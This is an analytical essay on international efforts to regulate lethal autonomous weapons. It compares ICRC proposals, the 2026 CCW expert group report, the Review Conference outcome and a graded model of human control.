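In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that second ban would cover weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban depends on what triggers the attack rather than on who dies. It would allow a missile that homes in on a tank, even though the missile kills the crew, but not a drone that homes in on the outline of a man with a rifle.

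The ICRC's main reason is that it struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't carry a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. Better software could weaken the first reason but not the others, and a more accurate weapon might appeal more to a government that wanted to hunt its opponents.

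The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons aimed at objects to attack only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus that is a lawful target while soldiers are using it to get to the front may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon arrives. This restriction is easier to check than a demand for meaningful control, because a reviewer can look at the list of objects a weapon searches for. It would also limit armies, since their weapons could not search for the ordinary pick-up trucks that fighters often travel in.

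The ICRC also wants people to be able to limit where, for how long and on what scale a weapon operates, including the number of attacks it makes. It told the expert group in September that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. On that view, the missile that searches for ten minutes among tanks its crew has just seen can be lawful even though no one can recall it.

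### What the expert group agreed

The newest official text is the report the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The group left open what kind of instrument that would be, and the report itself is not a treaty.

The report first describes the weapons by what they can do alone. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded on the final day that states understood this description to depend on what a system is "capable of doing", whatever its designers built it for. The group had declined proposals based on purpose. A gun built to stop missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it probably fits the description.

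The chair also recorded an understanding that attacking a particular formation picked out by the planners doesn't make a weapon autonomous, but choosing its own targets within a class they have specified does. This closely follows the American distinction between the four tanks a crew has seen and whatever tank turns up in the valley. It fits awkwardly with the emphasis on capability, though, since the weapon has the same capabilities in both cases.

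States disagreed over the order of the words in the duty of control. In December 2025 the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last week the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that an army needs several kinds of control, only one of which is exercised by people, and that judgement must stay human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one.

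The underlying question in the quarrel was when people have to exercise control. The chair had earlier asked states whether "context-appropriate" control could come before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. One proposal in the final week would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant control, which contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. Canada thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, and before or during an attack.

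States also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Canada saw them as options that depended on the context and did not all have to apply together. The ICRC considered every measure necessary, though the details would vary. It pointed out that the measures were already modest, because none set a maximum area or time and some required only that users be able to impose a limit, even if they don't.

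The final report lacks some of the protections in earlier drafts. It no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the changes to certain states, including Russia and the United States. When presenting the report, the chair said that its safety measures are still based on a requirement that the weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

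Predictability was a more useful term than "can be understood", because an engineer can test how often a weapon does what its users expect, and a commander can be at fault for ignoring the result. "Can be understood" leaves open who must understand the weapon and how well. The expert group's report restricts weapons that can't comply with the law of war, but that law already forbids armies to use them unlawfully. The report includes neither a specific ban on attacking people nor a restriction to objects that are military by nature, the two limits that would have added most to existing law.

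### No mandate for a treaty

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Decisions there require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block one. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

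States adopted neither, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news service JURIST reports that the expert group instead received a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Russia used the consensus rule most forcefully. Citing press accounts, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates got around the veto by talking informally. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions because the law of war already applies in full, and that it thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. It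 accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose the form.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to prohibitions and asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Turkey had already stated for the record that the September text created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. France suggested a document with some binding parts and some voluntary ones.

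A majority broadly supported the seven states. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots used a looser test and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Supporters argued that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria added that without common rules, states would develop many different national interpretations. Panama wanted human control in the text partly so that courts could establish who was responsible for a war crime. Some leading supporters softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

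The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained that the diluted mandate delays a ban on weapons that target people. Campaigners want more than a duty to exercise control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argued that the draft required people to exercise control but didn't make clear that weapons that inherently lack human control should be illegal. A ban would stop such weapons before an army bought them, whereas a duty alone might only give investigators someone to blame after an attack.

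Russia is right that existing law already forbids a commander to release a weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target. But that law doesn't specify whether a missile may search for ten minutes or ten hours. The proposed measures don't give a number either, but they are useful because they would make commanders ask the question and record an answer. Russia's claim that the weapons could spare civilians is not an argument against every limit, because it supports keeping a weapon that can tell tanks from buses but not letting it search for days.

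### A graded scale of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a rule that demands different amounts of control for different attacks. They start from five levels of human supervision that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised. In slightly adapted form, these are:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
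4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

At level 1, Sharkey requires that the person know what is happening in the target area at the time, have long enough to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to call off the attack quickly. Sharkey distrusts level 3 because a person who sees a single recommendation tends to accept it. Choosing among several recommendations requires comparing them, although an operator can still just pick the top one.

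Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, levels 1 and 2 of human control are the default for every weapon, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave in battle. States could allow less human control only through an internationally agreed list of exceptions. Each exception would be an if-then rule about the mission, the place and the machine's task. It would also have to preserve the person's roles as a safeguard, as someone a court can hold to account, and as the moral agent behind the decision.

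A ship's missile defence is the easiest exception. It protects a crew from munitions, operates on the open sea, and has to recognise fast objects on a collision course. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why people can supervise many existing systems of this kind. The operator sits beside the weapon, can notice when circumstances change and can switch it off. The targets are also simple enough for the operator to understand what might trigger an attack. The rule might therefore treat level 4 as enough for a system that defends a crewed ship against munitions, away from civilian air traffic. Near an airliner's route, the exception would not apply, and a crew member would have to choose each target.

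How the law should treat an anti-tank weapon in open country depends largely on what the crew has seen. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo fired at one observed line of tanks as level 1, so it needs no exception. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model is at level 5 after launch, and states would have to decide whether to list it as an exception. A reasonable exception might cover weapons that attack only tanks, for no more than ten minutes, in an area that people have observed within the past hour and closed to farm traffic. The planners' work would then achieve most of what an approval step does. Amoroso and Tamburrini might still reject the exception, given their unease about missiles that search inside a box drawn by an operator.

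An **anti-personnel drone in a city** fails on all three counts. Its mission is to kill people, the place is full of civilians, and the task includes noticing that a man has dropped his rifle or is carrying a child. The default applies, so a person must choose each target, with enough time and information to satisfy Sharkey's conditions. If the radio link fails, the drone must not attack anyone the operator hasn't already chosen. Jamming often breaks that link, so the rule would make such drones much less useful, and armies would press for an exception.

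The table compares how different rules would treat the three weapons, assuming that the missile selects which tank to hit and the drone selects its own victims.

| Rule | Ship's missile defence | Missile searching for any tank | Drone choosing people in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on unaided attacks | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| U.S. directive | Allowed, without senior review if supervised | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review |
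| ICRC proposals | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits | Banned |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Allowed if its use complies with the law of war | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed on the same condition |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Allowed as an agreed exception | Banned unless states agree an exception | Banned |

All the rules except the flat ban allow the ship's defence, so that case gives little reason to prefer one of them over another. They differ most over the drone. The expert group's condition would probably exclude it today, because a machine that can't recognise surrender can't reliably comply with the law. But a government would be the first to judge whether its own drone met the condition, and one that trusted the software could decide that it did.

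The graded model has practical drawbacks. Even with only three types each of mission, place and task, states would have 27 combinations to discuss, and the expert group needed three years to agree on far less. Levels are also a poor guide to the quality of human control, so Sharkey's conditions matter more than his levels. The operator with the unreadable list, for example, could technically be at level 2.

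The default has one political advantage. Under the graded model, a state that withheld its consent to an exception would keep the strict rule in place, whereas withholding consent now keeps the weapons free of new rules. But the states that most want freedom to build these weapons would have to join the treaty first.

### Rules and the reasons for them

Someone who thinks a weapon's independence is bad in itself should want the law to limit, function by function, what weapons may do alone, and would regard the exemption for ship defences as a regrettable concession. Someone who values human control for its own sake should prefer a duty to keep every weapon under human control, including unguided rockets, and might even welcome a self-guiding missile that follows its crew's choice more closely.

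If human control matters because it makes attacks more accurate, the law should require whatever tests show reduces mistakes. Often that would mean restricting targets, area and time, and having a person who can cancel an attack. The law wouldn't usually let people start an attack against the software's recommendation, because the case for that power is much weaker. The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons that target objects fit this aim well. Its proposed ban on those that target people fits as long as software is bad at telling fighters from civilians. If that changed, the ban would have to rest on its other reasons.

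To keep people responsible for what a weapon does, the law should assign duties in advance to named engineers, commanders and officials. The American senior review does part of this, but requiring an operator to press a button does not.

People who accept the dignity argument have the strongest reason to ban autonomous attacks on people, however accurate the weapons become. Campaigners call the danger "digital dehumanization", and Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prevent it. But a system can also reduce people to data with a human in the loop, and a treaty on autonomous weapons may not cover such a system.

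### Software that only recommends targets

Most of these texts leave out decision-support systems. The expert group's description requires an attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so a system that needs a person's approval normally falls outside it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), likewise treats software that draws an operator's attention to objects as assistance to a system that a human operates. The broad phrase about components operating together might cover recommendation software that feeds an autonomous weapon, but it would not cover the same software if its output went to a pilot.

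The American directive also governs semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers a weapon's built-in software for pointing out targets to an operator. It wasn't written for planning software that serves a whole headquarters. In a legal position paper, the ICRC (2026) lists the integration of AI into targeting among the trends that risk eroding existing protections, along with swarms and looser limits on where people use autonomous weapons.

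Lawmakers could cover these systems by adding the clause on nominal human input, which would not count a person who can't assess a recommendation as a safeguard. They could also write a separate duty to check each recommended target against information that the software didn't supply. The second option is clearer, because investigators can more easily find out whether anyone looked at a recent photograph than whether an approval was nominal. It would also have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where a ban on autonomous weapons would have made no difference because people sent Tomahawks to a fixed place.
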